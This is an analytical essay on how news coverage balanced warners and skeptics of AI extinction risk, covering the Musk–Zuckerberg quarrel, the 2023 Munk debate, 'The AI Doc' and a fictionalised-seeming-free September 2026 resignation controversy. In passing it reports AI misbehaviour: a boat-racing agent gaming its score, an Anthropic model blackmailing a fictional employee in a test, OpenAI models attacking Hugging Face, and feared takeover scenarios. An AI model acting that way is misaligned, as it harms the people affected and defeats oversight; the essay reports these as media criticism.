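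Fortune's account, *Elon Musk Blasts Harvard's Steven Pinker Over Comments Dismissing the Threat* (Morris, 2018), quotes both men but is openly one-sided. Morris calls Pinker's remark "deeply silly" and explains that we can learn little from a car designed not to hit people about whether some future machine might decide to harm them. He is right about this. A charge of hypocrisy is also beside the point, because Musk could be a hypocrite and still be correct. But Morris also reminds readers that Pinker is a psychologist and linguist, "not a technologist", and does not mention that Musk is not an AI researcher either.

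Pinker had a better argument than the one about cars. In a later interview, which C C reposted on a discussion forum as *Steven Pinker Interview + Could robots be counselors?*, he replied that "general AI" was probably an incoherent concept, because intelligence has to be defined relative to particular goals and the knowledge needed to reach them. If so, Musk could not use his distinction to defend his warning. A psychologist can contribute to this disagreement about the nature of intelligence, but a podcast remark and a tweet were too short to address it.

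### Three articles compared

Three articles on Musk and Zuckerberg show how differently reporters handled the same quarrel. AFP's news agency report, *Musk, Zuckerberg duel over artificial intelligence* (2017), and Samuelson's (2017) Fortune article, *Elon Musk Just Dissed Mark Zuckerberg's Understanding of Artificial Intelligence*, both appeared on July 25. Metz's New York Times feature followed almost a year later. The counts below include only paragraphs mainly about one man.

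| Article | Paragraphs on Musk | Paragraphs on Zuckerberg | AI researchers quoted | Survey of the field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFP | 10 | 5 | None | None |
| Samuelson | 2 | 1 | None | None |
| Metz | About 11 | About 7 | Selman, Brooks, Etzioni, Hassabis | None |

The warner got more room than the skeptic in all three. AFP's headline presents a duel, but its reporter gives Musk twice as many paragraphs, partly because Musk had said more over the years. The two men are even if measured by direct quotation, at about 45 words each.

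The two short articles give readers little help in judging the risk. AFP reports Musk's fear that people would become like house cats beside a superior machine, his plan to link brains to computers, and the AI "butler" that Zuckerberg had built for his family. It does not explain why a machine might or might not turn on people. Samuelson opens with "Popcorn, please" and calls Musk's tweet "the latest punch". She says that Zuckerberg listed ways AI would improve lives but does not name them. One of her sentences attributes the "pretty irresponsible" warnings to the Facebook chief instead of Musk, an error that matters little because her story is about the insult.

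Metz's feature is much better. About half its paragraphs concern neither man. Some describe an experiment in which OpenAI trained a system to score points in a boat-racing video game, and the system did so by spinning in circles and ramming other boats. This gives readers an example of a machine pursuing the goal its makers specified instead of the one they intended. The feature also gives readers evidence that experts who build AI can be wrong about how fast it will advance. Metz reports that two weeks before Google's DeepMind laboratory unveiled a program that could beat a professional at the board game Go, LeCun said such a machine was unlikely to exist.

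The researchers in the feature disagree with one another. Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell, says that people are building systems but "we cannot understand their impact". Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, tells the writer Sam Harris, who shares Musk's worries, that Harris has made the problem up. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, says that philosophers, social scientists and writers take Musk's side, but that among AI scientists the worry is "very much a fringe argument". Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, considers both Musk's and Zuckerberg's views extreme. Metz also quotes Allan Dafoe, who studied AI governance at Oxford, on how respectable the subject had become.

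Readers needed to know at this point how many experts shared the worry, but Metz gives no number. Etzioni's statement describes how expert opinion divides, which is what weight-of-evidence reporting would supply, but he is a participant in the argument. Metz does not check the statement, although researchers had argued in public in 2016 about how many of them shared the worry. Near the end, he adds that tech leaders and scientists who mock Musk "seem to be moving toward his point of view". A reader could conclude either that the warners were a fringe or that they were winning.

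The feature's closest thing to a count is its account of a private meeting in January 2017, where someone asked each of nine panelists whether superintelligence was possible. All said yes except Musk, who jokingly said no. But nine people at a meeting organized by the Future of Life Institute are not a fair sample, and people can think superintelligence is possible without thinking it is dangerous.

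### Fame as a stand-in for expertise

Readers who cannot judge an argument about AI have to judge the person making it, and fame is the easiest quality to see. The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over?* compared Musk to Iron Man's alter ego and told its readers that when such a pioneer worries about AI, "the world listens". The biologist Richard Dawkins went further in a Scientific American interview quoted by the blog Afflictor, saying that Musk was a genius and that "you have to listen to what he says". Musk's success in rocketry is some evidence of general ability but weak evidence about whether AI will kill everyone.

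In *Epistemic Trespassing* (2018), the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne defines trespassers as experts in one field who pass judgment in another where they lack expertise. His examples include the chemist Linus Pauling, who won two Nobel Prizes and then promoted large doses of vitamin C as a treatment for cancer, and Richard Dawkins, for his writing on religion. Ballantyne notes that journalists coax sound bites out of famous academics, who may find trespassing almost impossible to resist.

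According to Ballantyne, an expert needs enough of a field's evidence and enough skill to interpret it. People who realize they lack either have a reason to be less confident, unless they can show that what they lack doesn't matter. They might argue that the other field has nothing relevant to offer, that their own evidence already settles the question, or that their skills carry over. He thinks people who judge questions outside their field can rarely rely on any of these arguments.

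The last defense is the most tempting for a physicist or an engineer. Ballantyne tests it against psychological research on whether people can use what they know in new settings. In one study, historians and high school students interpreted conflicting documents about the Battle of Lexington. Specialists in American history did best, but other historians did better than the students. In another study, people who had solved a puzzle about medicine failed to solve one about warfare that had the same underlying structure. By analogy, Hawking's opinion on AI was probably worth more than a random person's and less than a well-informed specialist's. Ballantyne would also ask for a track record in AI, which Hawking did not have.

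Musk and Zuckerberg were closer to the subject. Both employed AI researchers, and Musk told the governors that he had access to "the very most cutting edge AI". He was claiming evidence that others lacked, but his listeners could not check it, and access to a system does not make someone good at predicting its successors. Zuckerberg had LeCun to advise him. Ballantyne recommends something like this. He suspects that people must trespass to answer most important questions, and he suggests that they never do so alone. But executives choose which experts to hire, so Zuckerberg's agreement with LeCun is weaker evidence than it looks.

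The objection also applies to AI researchers. Ballantyne calls a question "hybridized" when answering it takes evidence or skills from two or more fields. Extinction risk is such a question, because it depends on how AI systems will work, what intelligence is, how companies and governments compete, and how people respond to danger. Pinker knows about one of these subjects, and a machine-learning professor may know about only one. Brooks, for example, dismissed Hawking and the astronomer Martin Rees because "they don't work in AI themselves", AIwire reported. He said people who do work in it know how hard it is to get anything to function as a product. That experience is good evidence about the robots of 2017, but much weaker evidence about systems that companies might build decades later.

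Everyone in these episodes used the objection about expertise only against opponents. Brooks applied it to the warners, Musk to Zuckerberg, and Morris to Pinker. In November 2018 the Washington think tank ITIF (2018) pointed out that Musk's expertise was in engineering, not computer science, and added that the computer scientists who build and study AI had "a completely different view". A reader could hardly defer to those scientists without knowing how many of them held that view.

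Critics of Ballantyne's idea dispute where the boundaries of expertise lie. The economics writer Noah Smith asks in Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* who gets to define them. That question is especially hard to answer here, because Brooks would count people who build AI as the experts, while Yampolskiy would count specialists in safety and exclude most of the people Brooks trusts. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, argue that trespassers can justify themselves more often than most philosophers have recognized. But they also require trespassers to have a good sense of how and to whom to defer, which means taking the experts' opinions and the shape of their debates very seriously. Calling the other side hysterical or limited in understanding does not meet that standard.

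Ballantyne also distinguishes between investigating a question outside one's field and holding a confident opinion on it. Hawking's "could" and Zuckerberg's "unless we really mess something up" made their claims more defensible than the headlines based on them. In June 2020 Pinker discussed AI with Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, on a Future of Life Institute podcast. They spent about 40 minutes on whether superintelligent AI threatens humanity, much longer than either side usually gets in a news story that pairs opposing views.

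### Were these stories falsely balanced?

The quarrel differs from the climate stories that made false balance famous, because neither Musk nor Zuckerberg was an expert on extinction risk. A reporter who treated them as equals described their standing accurately, but readers did not learn what experts in the field thought.

Coverage of a dispute between two executives can still be falsely balanced. AFP's report meets two of the three conditions for false balance, because it presents the sides as comparable and does not say how experts divide. It states that the debate "underscored the rift in the tech community" over whether intelligent machines would be a blessing or a curse, but the two executives are the only members of that community it quotes. The third condition is that expert opinion was in fact lopsided, which has to be checked against surveys.

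The short format does not entirely excuse AFP and Samuelson, because reporters could have said more about the field even on deadline. In an article on the same quarrel, the World Economic Forum (2017) reported that AI leaders generally expected human-level AI to be several decades away, that some doubted it would ever come, and that many experts thought superintelligence would quickly follow if it did. AIwire cited a recent survey in which AI experts expected machines to take over all human work within 120 years. Neither passage covers extinction, and the first has no numbers, but each gives readers some information about the field in a sentence or two.

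### The case for covering the quarrel

Reporters had a good reason to quote Musk and Zuckerberg, whatever their expertise, because both men could decide what got built. Facebook was among Silicon Valley's largest investors in AI. Musk had helped found OpenAI and in 2015 had given $10 million to the Future of Life Institute. He was also asking for regulation that would bind Facebook, and Zuckerberg had worried about what lawmakers thought since at least 2014. If two people with that much power disagree about whether their technology is dangerous, the disagreement is news, just as a dispute between two senators would be.

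These facts fit Bennett's indexing theory better than the idea that reporters invented the quarrel. Other wealthy people in technology were divided too. Business Insider listed Peter Thiel and Reid Hoffman among those who had put money into a project to keep AI safe, and Bill Gates had voiced concern. Jeff Bezos, according to The Obsolete Newsletter, said in 2018 that the idea of an AI overlord was "overhyped". Still, interviewers drew out the disagreement and made it more personal. Döpfner named Musk in 2016, and so did the question that Zuckerberg answered from his backyard.

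The argument from power justifies stories about who controls AI and what they intend to do with it, but it doesn't make Musk's or Zuckerberg's opinion good evidence about the risk. AFP at least mentions Facebook's investments and Musk's role in a nonprofit research company. Samuelson mentions neither, so her readers could not tell why the two men's views should matter. The argument also doesn't apply to Hawking or Pinker, though Pinker did have a new book, *Enlightenment Now*.

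The quarrel also led some reporters to consult researchers. On July 26, 2017, a day after Samuelson's article, Vanian wrote in Fortune's *Mark Zuckerberg Argues Against Elon Musk's View of Artificial Intelligence… Again* (2017) that many AI experts shared Zuckerberg's beliefs. The article quoted Pedro Domingos, a machine-learning professor who had told Wired that attempts to educate Musk about real and imaginary dangers had failed. TheWrap, which had announced a "flame war" the day before, asked experts for their views. One of them, Sameer Singh of the University of California, Irvine, called Musk "definitely too negative", according to the university's *Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg's Artificial Intelligence Divide* (2017). Brooks and robotics executives from Amazon and Toyota rejected Musk's warnings at an MIT event, according to Axios' *Robotics experts dismiss Musk's call for AI regulation*.

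In Discover's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Respond to Elon Musk's Dire Warning for U.S. Governors*, one expert agreed with Musk that governments should regulate AI, but wanted them to start with biased algorithms, autonomous weapons and threats to privacy. This response fit neither side of the feud because it supported Musk's policy but rejected his reason for it. A story limited to the two billionaires would have left it out.

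Most of the experts whom reporters found in July 2017 leaned against Musk. If they were typical, the duel stories made his warning seem better supported among researchers than it was, as critics of the warners maintain. But they may not have been typical. Reporters had asked for reactions to Musk, and people who think a celebrity is talking nonsense about their work have a strong reason to respond. Some who responded worked for companies that sold robots or cars. Singh said that he and many other AI researchers were positive about the technology because otherwise they would not be working on it. People who expect AI to end in disaster may choose another career, so a survey of AI researchers may find more optimism than the evidence alone would produce.

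## Scientists, executives and politicians as opposing voices, 2023 to 2026

In 2017, most AI researchers whom reporters asked about Elon Musk's warnings dismissed them. In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton left Google and told the New York Times that he had once thought general AI was decades away but now expected it sooner, as Lichtenberg (2026) recounts in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. Later that month Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three winners of the 2018 Turing Award, signed the one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

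The third, Yann LeCun of Meta, did not sign. He knew the technology as well as the other two but thought the danger was tiny, which made him an ideal second voice for a reporter following the balance norm.

### One laureate against another

Stories that paired Hinton with LeCun avoided the main weakness of the Musk and Zuckerberg stories, because both scientists could explain why a machine might or might not escape control. But readers learned almost nothing from the pairing about the rest of the field. Reporters called the three laureates because they were famous and had strong opinions, so they were not a random sample of AI researchers. Even in a random sample of three, one skeptic would be statistically compatible with a field in which anywhere from about 1% to about 90% were skeptics.

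Readers who wanted to trust a laureate such as Hinton would also have had to choose between different figures for his estimate of the chance of catastrophe. Axios and Lichtenberg put it at 10% to 20%, while *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* lists it as 50%.

LeCun's employer, Meta, had a stake in the argument because it was building AI and faced possible regulation. He has since founded a company based on a view he was already defending in 2023, that language models, the technology behind chatbots, will not lead to human-level AI. He has a financial interest in being right about that, though someone could share his view and still fear whatever replaces language models.

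### The Munk Debate of June 2023

On June 22, 2023, the Munk Debates, a Toronto series, held a sold-out debate at Roy Thomson Hall on the motion "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Bengio and Max Tegmark argued for the motion, and LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued against it, according to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI*. Mitchell is a professor at the Santa Fe Institute who has worked on analogical reasoning and complex systems. Each speaker had six minutes to open, followed by short rebuttals, about 40 minutes of open discussion and closing statements.

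The most detailed account is by Karl von Wendt, who does outreach on AI risk and describes himself as heavily biased toward the warners. The table condenses the summary in his *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023).

| Speaker | Side | Is superhuman AI possible in the foreseeable future? | How large is the risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tegmark | For | Yes | Above 10% |
| Bengio | For | Yes, in 5 to 20 years | High enough to take seriously |
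| LeCun | Against | Yes, but important elements are missing | About that of an asteroid wiping people out |
| Mitchell | Against | No | Negligible |

LeCun agreed with Bengio that superhuman AI was coming, but he argued that engineers would make it docile, that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate, and that well-meaning people would have better AI than malicious ones. His partner, Mitchell, argued that AI would remain below human level for a long time and that talk of extinction was ungrounded speculation. If machines overtook people within a decade, Mitchell's main argument would fail and LeCun's would be tested. A two-sided format hides this difference because it puts both of them on the "against" side.

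Mitchell also argued that a superintelligent machine would be clever enough to understand what people really wanted. One reader of von Wendt's post thought the warners had missed the obvious reply that a machine could understand people's wishes and not care about them. The disagreement is about whether understanding a goal leads a system to adopt it. Two hours on stage gave the speakers time to reach this question, though they did not settle it.

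Before the debate, 67% of the audience voted for the motion and 33% against, and 92% said they might change their minds. The voting system broke down at the end of the evening, so the organizers collected the final votes by email. The video shows a closing result of 61% to 39%, but a reader of von Wendt's post later quoted a final count of 64% to 36% from the debate's website.

Munk Debates awards victory to the side that gains votes, so the skeptics won although almost two thirds of the voters still disagreed with them. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) reports a three-point swing and a win for the "Con team". Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D*, a blog post from the following week, reports a four-point swing, and rounding probably explains the difference. The Canadian news site The Hub led with the majority view in a headline that Munk Debates (2023) reposted,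 reporting that AI poses an existential threat, according to the crowd, "although a few were persuaded otherwise". Both accounts are accurate, since Munk Debates scored the change in opinion and The Hub reported the final majority.

Munk Debates added that only 3% of the audience changed their opinions, but three percentage points was the net change, and the vote totals cannot show how many people switched. The totals would have been the same if 13% of the audience had moved from yes to no and 10% from no to yes.

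Even the net change may not be real. Nobody knows how many people answered the email. If 500 people had answered, and they were a random sample of the audience, the margin of error would be about four points, larger than the swing. But people who answer such an email are probably not a random sample. Von Wendt also counted the raised hands of spectators visible behind the stage and found nearly a tie, though those few seats are no better a sample than the email replies.

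The motion was also ambiguous, because "poses an existential threat" can mean that AI might destroy humanity or that it probably will. A voter who put the chance at 2% could honestly have chosen either side. Voters apparently could not choose "undecided", since the opening figures add up to 100%. At an earlier debate in another series, on whether to distrust the promises of AI, 29% of the audience began as undecided, according to Vice's *How to turn people cynical about artificial intelligence*. When undecided voters pick a side, the resulting swing reflects a first opinion more than a change of mind.

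The Munk vote is therefore weak evidence about persuasion and no evidence about the public, since the voters had chosen to spend an evening on the subject. It is also no evidence about researchers' opinions. The most relevant exchange about those came later, when Bengio commented on a post by von Wendt to correct it. Von Wendt, though a well-informed sympathizer, had mistakenly written that Bengio put the existential risk at 10% to 50%. Bengio explained that the figure was a forecast about superhuman AI, not the existential risk, and that he had got it by asking for a show of hands at a workshop of researchers, most of whom had little or no exposure to AI safety. A show of hands at one workshop is a poor survey, but it was an attempt to find out what people outside the debate thought.

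Spectators disagreed about who had argued better. Von Wendt thought the warners had a much stronger case. One of his readers thought LeCun and Mitchell had made the best points and that Tegmark had attacked straw men, but he still moved toward Bengio's position because the skeptics had told him nothing new.

### The dispute over "The AI Doc"

Public interest in the risk of human extinction from AI then faded for a while. On March 24, 2026, *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), a podcast from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, observed that people had gone back to using AI for work, school and children's birthday parties. Three days later, a documentary on the subject opened in American theaters.

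"The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist", directed by Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell, follows Roher as he prepares to become a father and asks prominent people in AI whether the world will be safe for his child. Nirit Weiss-Blatt accused the film of false balance for placing Fei-Fei Li next to Eliezer Yudkowsky. In her Techdirt review, she also argues that it "sane-washes" warners by leaving out their more extreme proposals. Yudkowsky has written that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike, and Connor Leahy, who runs an AI company, has called for a 20-year pause. Viewers would have judged both men differently if they had known this.

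That is a good reason for more background on the interviewees, but it does not establish false balance. The charge depends on the gap between Li's credentials and Yudkowsky's, which results from the choice of pair. If Bengio replaced Yudkowsky, viewers would hear a less extreme warning from someone with at least as much standing as Li.

The film's range of voices is also wider than the charge implies. Weiss-Blatt names 19 interviewees in an incomplete list. She describes five as doomers and two more, Tristan Harris and Yuval Noah Harari, as populists. Five work on or write about AI ethics, among them the linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru. Two are enthusiasts for faster progress. Four run AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, and Dario and Daniela Amodei of Anthropic. The other is Li. Mark Zuckerberg declined to take part, and Musk agreed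 but never turned up. Only seven of the 19 are alarmed voices, so the film does not divide its interviewees evenly between two camps, and the ethics researchers represent a position that paired stories usually leave out.

However, a head count doesn't measure screen time or order, and a director can interview people from every camp and still give one of them the conclusion. Weiss-Blatt is more convincing on this point. The film opens with the worst predictions and ends with a call to action from Harris and a code that sends viewers to a website for recruiting activists. It presents Harris as standing between the doomers and the enthusiasts, but his organization received $500,000 from the Future of Life Institute, partly for work on messaging among people concerned with existential risk. In a reply to readers, Weiss-Blatt accepted that the film includes the optimists' claims and based her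 criticism on the ending.

Neither LeCun nor Mitchell is on her list. If nobody in the film made their technical case, that would be a more serious problem than Yudkowsky's lack of a degree, and it's odd that she doesn't pursue it.

Weiss-Blatt also disputes the film's accuracy. In the film, Jeffrey Ladish, who studies dangerous AI behavior, says that an Anthropic model learned by itself to blackmail a fictional employee. Weiss-Blatt replies that the researchers had put heavy pressure on the model and tried hundreds of prompts before it did so. Viewers needed to know this because a result that takes hundreds of attempts is much less alarming than a spontaneous one, though still not reassuring. She also objects to the journalist Karen Hao's claim that data centers could leave people without drinking water. Hao writes about present harms, so the filmmakers' failure to check claims was not limited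 to those made by doomers.

Other reviewers also wanted tougher questions, but not all of them thought the film was slanted toward doom. One reviewer Weiss-Blatt quotes thought the film gave both doomers and enthusiasts so much time for their wildest predictions that the first half resembled "an overlong advertisement for the technology".

### September 2026

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic after four months there. He had previously spent a few years at OpenAI. He accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives", and wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" by the end of the decade. He added that this was not a marketing stunt, and that senior people sounded calmer in the press than in private.

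X had recorded more than 70 million views by the next evening, and Axios' *The AI twilight zone* soon put the figure at 142 million. More senior people had already said much the same to far smaller audiences. Lichtenberg gives 6.1 million views for the post in which Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024 over its neglect of safety, and about 1 million for Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support ways of deliberately pacing development, but the letter had far less effect than Coxon did.

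Timing probably explains part of the difference. In July, OpenAI models had carried out a cyberattack on another AI company, Hugging Face, and many Americans were already angry about data centers and electricity bills. Lichtenberg also suggests an "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a process in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, so Coxon's reach is no evidence for or against his warning. But Lichtenberg is wrong to treat the views as "over 100 million accounts" speaking in favor of the idea. A view only means that the post appeared on someone's screen, and the same person can account for several views.

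The story grew when Evan Hubinger of Anthropic publicly agreed with Coxon. Hubinger put the chance of extinction at over 10% and said the company had no plan for keeping superintelligence under control. He ran the team responsible for that problem and was staying at Anthropic, while Coxon was a junior employee who was leaving. Two other Anthropic safety researchers supported the account, and one of them, Joe Benton, called it "broadly accurate".

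PBS News Hour covered the story the next day in a seven-minute segment, *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026). The only guest was Amrith Ramkumar, the Wall Street Journal reporter who had interviewed Coxon. The segment was careful in some ways. The host pointed out that nobody was describing a chatbot that wanted to kill people, and Ramkumar explained the feared sequence, in which AI systems improve themselves, learn to reject human commands and gain control of drones or robots. He also said that the warners were not necessarily calling this likely.

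PBS viewers heard the skeptics' case only at second hand. Ramkumar reported the view of David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the president on AI, that companies like Anthropic exaggerate the danger to raise money and obtain rules that suit them. Ramkumar answered that Coxon had left and did not necessarily have anything to gain. No one on the program doubted that AI could become uncontrollable, a question LeCun and Mitchell had spent an evening arguing about. Nor did anyone tell viewers that some researchers rejected the warners' reasoning.

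By then politicians of both parties had responded. Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, said the companies were racing blindly to build "a death machine". Ted Cruz, a Republican senator who usually stressed the need to beat China, called the risks "dangerous and frightening". On Saturday, September 12, Dario Amodei published a 3,800-word essay calling for slower development. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet. Altman agreed that weekend that slowing down would be worth it.

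On September 14, NBC's "Today" opened with co-host Savannah Guthrie announcing a "Doomsday warning!" from the country's leading AI developers. Her guest, a journalist from The Atlantic, said people should be "extremely worried". This account comes from *Networks embrace their latest form of panic* (2026), a hostile Fox News column by Tim Graham, a longtime editor at the conservative media monitor NewsBusters. National Public Radio took a more inquiring approach in *What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential threat* (Brumfiel, 2026), which asked whether AI could wipe out humanity and, if so, how.

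### A president and a chip executive

The same Monday, President Donald Trump became the country's most prominent skeptic. In a series of posts, he called the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity a "HOAX", compared it to warnings about climate change, and said there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI that pleased only China. He wrote that the one guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. An Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), set these posts against the calls for oversight from Amodei, Altman and Musk. In 2017, Musk had been the only billionaire giving such warnings, and his main opponent had been the head of another technology company rather than the president.

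Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, had already described the risks as overblown when Trump phoned him during a live interview at the All-In Summit, a gathering of technology executives and investors in Los Angeles. Huang put him on speakerphone, and the president told the crowd that "the robots will not be taking over", according to Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*. The two men agreed that there was too much alarm. Nine days later, at another industry conference, Huang said "Enough predictions" and called forecasts of doom "hurtful", as Scribner (2026) reported in *Enough predictions*. Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies use to train their systems, so a slowdown in AI would cost it a great deal. Huang may still be right, but a reporter who used him as the opposing voice should have told the audience about this financial interest.

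Bennett's indexing theory fits this episode better than it fits any in the earlier period. A president can block regulation he opposes, so his opinion was news regardless of what he knew about machine learning. Cruz's reaction shows that the division did not simply follow party lines. But these men, like Musk and Zuckerberg, were not authorities on the risk just because they had power.

The skeptical argument also changed with the speakers. LeCun and Mitchell had said that the warners were mistaken, whereas Trump and Sacks accused them of ulterior motives. Sacks had described a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex", and he and his podcast co-hosts later suggested that the reaction to Coxon's post was a coordinated "psyop", or campaign of psychological manipulation. Like the charge of hypocrisy against Musk in 2018, these accusations can't establish how dangerous AI is.

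The accusations also conflict. Sacks accuses the companies of regulatory capture, meaning that they want regulation because it would protect them from competitors. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". If regulation would ruin the companies, asking for it is poor evidence of self-interest. A supporter of both men could say that the companies misjudge how regulation would affect them, but that would make the warnings a mistake rather than a scheme.

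A story that sets Trump's "hoax" against Hubinger's 10% also compares answers to different questions. Calling the warnings a hoax implies that the warners do not believe what they say, which is hard to accept when so many people inside the companies have signed warnings. They could still be wrong, but Trump offered no argument about how AI systems work to show that they are. A skeptical scientist would have given audiences an argument to weigh.

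David Muir's opening on ABC's "World News Tonight", which Graham quotes and dates to September 15, shows how one newscast handled the pairing. Muir began with Trump rejecting "new and dire warnings about AI", then mentioned the three rival AI companies that wanted to slow down. He then cited a warning from "a former AI researcher" of a greater than 10% chance that AI could kill all humans in a decade, and finished with Trump's remarks about a high-IQ president and a hoax. The 10% figure came from Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic. The PBS host had made a similar mistake. The error muddles the question of motive that Sacks had raised, because Coxon had given up his job, whereas Hubinger worked for a company weeks away from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion.

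### Critics who watched the same coverage

NewsBusters, which the conservative Media Research Center runs, attacked the evening broadcasts within hours. Bonilla (2026), in *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance*, accused the "Elitist Media" of campaigning for regulatory capture by spreading "hysterical fears". He praised CBS for letting viewers decide for themselves. Graham complained in a column that television news preferred frightening forecasts to facts, and that ABC had presented the story as Trump versus "the big brains".

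These critics objected to the tone of the broadcasts and to making the skeptic look like the less intelligent side. People sometimes summarize such complaints as a charge that the networks shut skeptics out, but that does not quite fit these broadcasts, since Muir started and ended his introduction with the country's leading skeptic.

Karl Bode, a technology journalist with no sympathy for Trump, was just as angry. In *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control* (Bode, 2026), he argued that the press's obsession with doomsday diverted attention from the collapse of American regulators. Ten days later, Bode's *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* (2026) argued that the industry had persuaded reporters to repeat "hyperbolic doomsday gibberish" that made its software sound more capable than it was. He complained that the New York Times had treated Coxon as a brave rebel even though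 Coxon had offered no evidence and had been at Anthropic only a short time.

Bode is right that reporters gave a great deal of weight to one junior employee's impressions. But he also says the press told the public that software had gained human-level awareness, whereas the PBS segment described a possible future system. He is also less convincing when he criticizes Coxon for his appearance on Fox News. Coxon said there that Trump could make a good deal with China on AI, and agreed with the president that doomsday scenarios about global warming were overplayed. Being wrong about the climate is a reason to doubt Coxon's judgment somewhat, but it is not much of an argument about AI.

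Several columnists agreed with Bode that the coverage served the industry. O'Connell (2026), in *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us all*, wrote that apocalyptic ideas feed a cycle of hype and help the companies attract investment. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, argued that working in AI makes people less reliable commentators on it, a criticism that would apply to LeCun as well as Hinton. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, objected that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption leaves out present harms.

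Bonilla and Bode are political opposites who nearly agree about the coverage. Bonilla thought the networks were working against the president's policy, while Bode thought they were protecting the president's rich supporters. Both believed that warners got too much room, and both suspected that this would lead to laws protecting the big AI companies. But Bonilla thought a good broadcast left the decision to viewers, while Bode thought the warners' claims were false and deserved almost no space, and that the networks should have heard from critics of corporate power instead.

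Each man therefore judged the coverage against a different idea of what it should have contained, and neither said how he would measure it. Muir's opening favors different sides depending on the measure. In the part Graham quotes, about 54 words describe the warnings and about 30 describe Trump and his response, which favors the warners. The order favors Trump, who comes first and last. The number of speakers favors the warners, with three companies and a researcher against one president. A critic can pick whichever measure supports the complaint, and a viewer has probably combined them all into one impression without noticing.

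Critics also choose which parts of the coverage to examine. Graham quotes the first seconds of broadcasts, which producers write to stop people changing the channel, so his examples would look alarming even if the reports that followed were measured. Two weeks after NewsBusters praised CBS, Houck (2026), in *We Are DOOMED*, accused both CBS and ABC of a "melt down" over the lack of new regulations from a White House summit on AI. CBS may have changed its approach, or the two writers may have applied different standards. Readers can't tell which, because neither article states a standard that could be applied equally to every network.

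In September 2026, critics on both the right and the left said that there was too much doom in the coverage, so editors could not take the complaints as a sign of balance, as they often do when both sides object. The complaints did not prove that the coverage was unbalanced either, since they came from critics who chose to write, and viewers who thought the networks had been too gentle on the AI companies may not have complained. Linehan (2026), in *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, objected that the coverage left its audience "uncomfortably short on answers", a complaint that depends less on which side one favors.

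## What studies of AI news found about who gets quoted

Content studies are better evidence on whether warners and skeptics were given equal weight, because critics of the September 2026 broadcasts picked their own examples and a few well-known articles from 2017 cannot show what the rest of the coverage was like. In a content study, researchers sample news items and code each one by fixed rules for its topic, tone or sources. Those who studied AI news found that most of it was about business, relied heavily on companies as sources and did not mention extinction.

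### Companies as the main source

*An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), by Brennen, Nielsen and Philip Howard, examined eight months of AI reporting in six mainstream British news outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were about new industry products, announcements and initiatives, from smartphones and running shoes to sex robots, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018). Industry supplied 33% of the unique sources and academia 17%. Industry sources outnumbered government sources six to one, and most were chief executives or other senior managers. In Bennett's study of the contra debate, by contrast, government officials voiced most of the opinions.

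The researchers also found that 12% of the articles mentioned Elon Musk. Stories pairing him with a skeptic therefore made up at most 12% of the articles, and probably well below that, because reporters had other reasons to mention him, such as his cars and rockets.

Canadian coverage looked similar. For *Entraîner l'actualité* (2023), Dandurand, Blottière and colleagues analyzed 7,244 articles about AI published from 2012 to 2021 in La Presse, Le Devoir, the Globe and Mail, the Toronto Star and Maclean's. They used software to identify the main topics and the people and organizations mentioned, and they interviewed 14 journalists. Nearly 45% of the French-language coverage ran in the business pages. One journalist estimated that the press presents new technology in a very "wow" way 90% of the time.

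Many computer scientists complain in private that coverage is relentlessly negative and obsessed with killer robots, according to Nielsen in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. Nielsen thinks the research contradicts them. He cites a review of 30 published studies, in which Saba Rebecca Brause and her co-authors report that most of the studies found a strong increase in AI coverage and "largely positive evaluations and economic framing". Nielsen helped write the British study, so his overview is not entirely independent, but other people wrote the review and the Canadian study.

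But positive coverage does not necessarily favor the skeptics. A cheerful article about AI in hospitals takes no position on extinction, and a person can dismiss the extinction risk while attacking AI companies, as Karl Bode did in September 2026. A large share of industry sources also does not mean a large share of skeptics, since the heads of several leading AI companies signed the extinction statement in 2023.

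### A small cast

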